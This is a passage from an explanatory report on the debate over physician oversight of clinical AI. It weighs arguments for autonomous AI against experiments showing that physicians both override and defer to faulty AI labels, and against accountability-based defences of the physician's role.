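Some physicians and investors think medicine should rely less on physician oversight. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made this case in *JAMA* in August 2026, and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes it. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its mistakes is likely to make care worse. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

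They cite several comparisons in which AI did better than physicians. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. In a 2023 randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

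Emanuel and his coauthors base their case against oversight on studies of physicians and AI working together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and his coauthors blame these results on physicians' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skills that physicians no longer practice.

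Vinas and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI can achieve more together than either can alone. Both descriptions are incomplete unless they add that people help when they are better at the task than the AI.

Emanuel and his coauthors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better. Two of the coauthors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

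The July experiments give some support to those who doubt the value of physician oversight, because the physicians did not reliably correct a faulty AI. But the AI was no better than the physicians, because its labels were worthless. If an autonomous system in Experiment 1 had treated every high-labeled patient and no low-labeled ones, about 27 of the 60 patients would have recovered, compared with about 34 under the average physician and 42 if everyone had taken the drug. By departing from the labels, the physicians gained about seven recoveries, nearly half of the number that would have been lost by following the labels strictly instead of treating everyone.

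The physicians may have departed from the label without recognizing that it was wrong, and some may have been hedging. Their departures slightly increased waste in Experiment 2, where they gave the useless drug to 34 or 35 patients on average, compared with the 30 who would have received it under strict adherence to the labels.

Those departures also produced evidence about whether the label was right. A system that never gave the drug to low-labeled patients could treat a million other people without producing evidence that it worked for the low-labeled ones. An autonomous system would have to treat some patients contrary to its own label, preferably choosing them at random, to test that label.

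Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the physician's role on different grounds. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment also means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, a decision with no single correct answer. They also think that someone has to take responsibility for that decision, and that a clinician who will do so weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose."

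The July experiments provide little evidence for or against this argument. The fictitious patients had no goals or circumstances for a physician to consider, and the physicians had no stake in the patients' outcomes. Parsons and Rodman could reasonably reply that physicians who had to face their patients again would have paid more attention to the outcomes, but nobody has tested that with this task.

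The experiments count against a stronger claim, that patients are safe from an AI's mistakes as long as a physician has the final say. Parsons and Rodman do not go that far. They write that a clinician truly owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision," and a physician who simply accepts a label has stopped doing so. Accountability may not prevent physicians from simply accepting the label. The mock-jury results suggest it could even encourage them to, because a physician who expects to answer for a bad outcome is in a safer position if the AI recommended the treatment.
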